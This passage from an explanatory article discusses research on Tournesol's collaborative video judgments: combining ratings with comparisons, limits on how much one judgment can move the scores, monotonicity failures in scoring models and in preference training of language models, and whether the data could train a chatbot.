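A one-sided group of enthusiasts would probably find it harder to promote something on Community Notes than on Tournesol, but Tournesol has the clearer guarantee about the effect of each additional account. The two protections could be combined, but Tournesol may have too few ratings per video to estimate contributors' viewpoints reliably.

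### Learning more from each judgment

Later work by Hoang and co-authors addresses the shortage of data. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with ordinary ratings, which are quicker to give. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the system learns. A thumbs-up means the video is better than this item, and a thumbs-down means it is worse.

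Ratings are good at separating bad videos from decent ones, but many of the best videos may get the highest mark, and comparisons can help rank those. In experiments with synthetic data and a fixed budget for collecting judgments, Fageot and colleagues found that combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone when the order of the top items mattered most and the system directed comparisons towards them. For Tournesol, this could mean asking for quick ratings of many videos and careful comparisons of the few best.

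They also proved a limit on how much changing one judgment can affect the scores. If ratings and slider positions run from −1 to 1 and the model uses no other information about the items, each change moves the whole list of scores by at most 4σ², where σ is the expected spread of the scores. This limit is 4 when σ = 1, but 196 at Tournesol's default of σ = 7, which is too large to offer much protection, although the real effect is probably far smaller. Because the limit applies to each judgment, it is a thousand times higher for somebody who submits a thousand judgments, so Tournesol would still need its separate limit on each person.

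Another way to make up for scarce data is to predict scores for videos that nobody has compared. In their 2025 paper on monotonicity, Fageot and colleagues show how this can go wrong even in a very simple model. Suppose the model scores videos only by how many jokes they contain. Video A has one joke, video B has two, and a third video has none. A contributor prefers A to B, so the model learns that jokes are bad. A's score then falls, perhaps below the third video's, even though the contributor's only judgment of A was favorable.

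They proved that this cannot happen if the model describes each video by its channel and gives it an individual score. A good judgment of one video then raises the expected score of others on the same channel. In tests on synthetic data, the model needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy. The model could also give attackers more influence, because a false judgment of one video would affect others that no honest person has rated.

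### Could the judgments train a chatbot?

The 2021 paper left open how a developer could use the database to build an ethical language model, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to train one on it. Tournesol's comparisons concern videos, while training a chatbot requires judgments of answers. This is a bigger obstacle than the number of comparisons, since Tournesol's 190,000 are over four times as many as the 42,537 pairs in the preference dataset that Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned.

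A developer could use transcripts instead. If the 35,000 videos average 15 minutes at 150 words a minute, their transcripts contain about 79 million words, or 2% of the length of English Wikipedia. That is far too little to replace web text in pretraining, but it might be enough for fine-tuning or for training a classifier that selects other texts. However, a video that people find worth recommending is not necessarily a good example of how to answer questions.

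Reusing the data would also remove some of the protection, because the limits on influence apply only when Tournesol computes the scores. A developer who trains directly on the public comparisons gives the most active contributors the most influence. Training on the finished scores would be safer. The 2021 paper asks people who reuse the data to make sure contributors still have a reason to answer honestly.

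Even honest and carefully weighted comparisons can have unintended effects on a language model. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. A training step sometimes lowered the score of the preferred answer or raised the score of the rejected one.

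The team, which includes Hoang and El-Mhamdi, proved a weaker guarantee for a broad class of training methods. If a model has reached a well-defined best fit and a developer adds one clear comparison with a very small weight, the preferred answer cannot become less likely relative to the rejected one. But both answers can become less likely overall. For example, a model might give the preferred answer 30% of the time, the rejected one 20% and a third answer 50%. After training, those figures might be 20%, 5% and 75%. The preferred answer has gone from 1.5 times to four times as likely as the rejected one, but users see it less often.

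Bareilles and colleagues warn that such effects could lead people to misreport their preferences. Tournesol's own model is monotonic, which prevents these effects in each contributor's scores, but that guarantee no longer applies once the same judgments are used to train a large language model.
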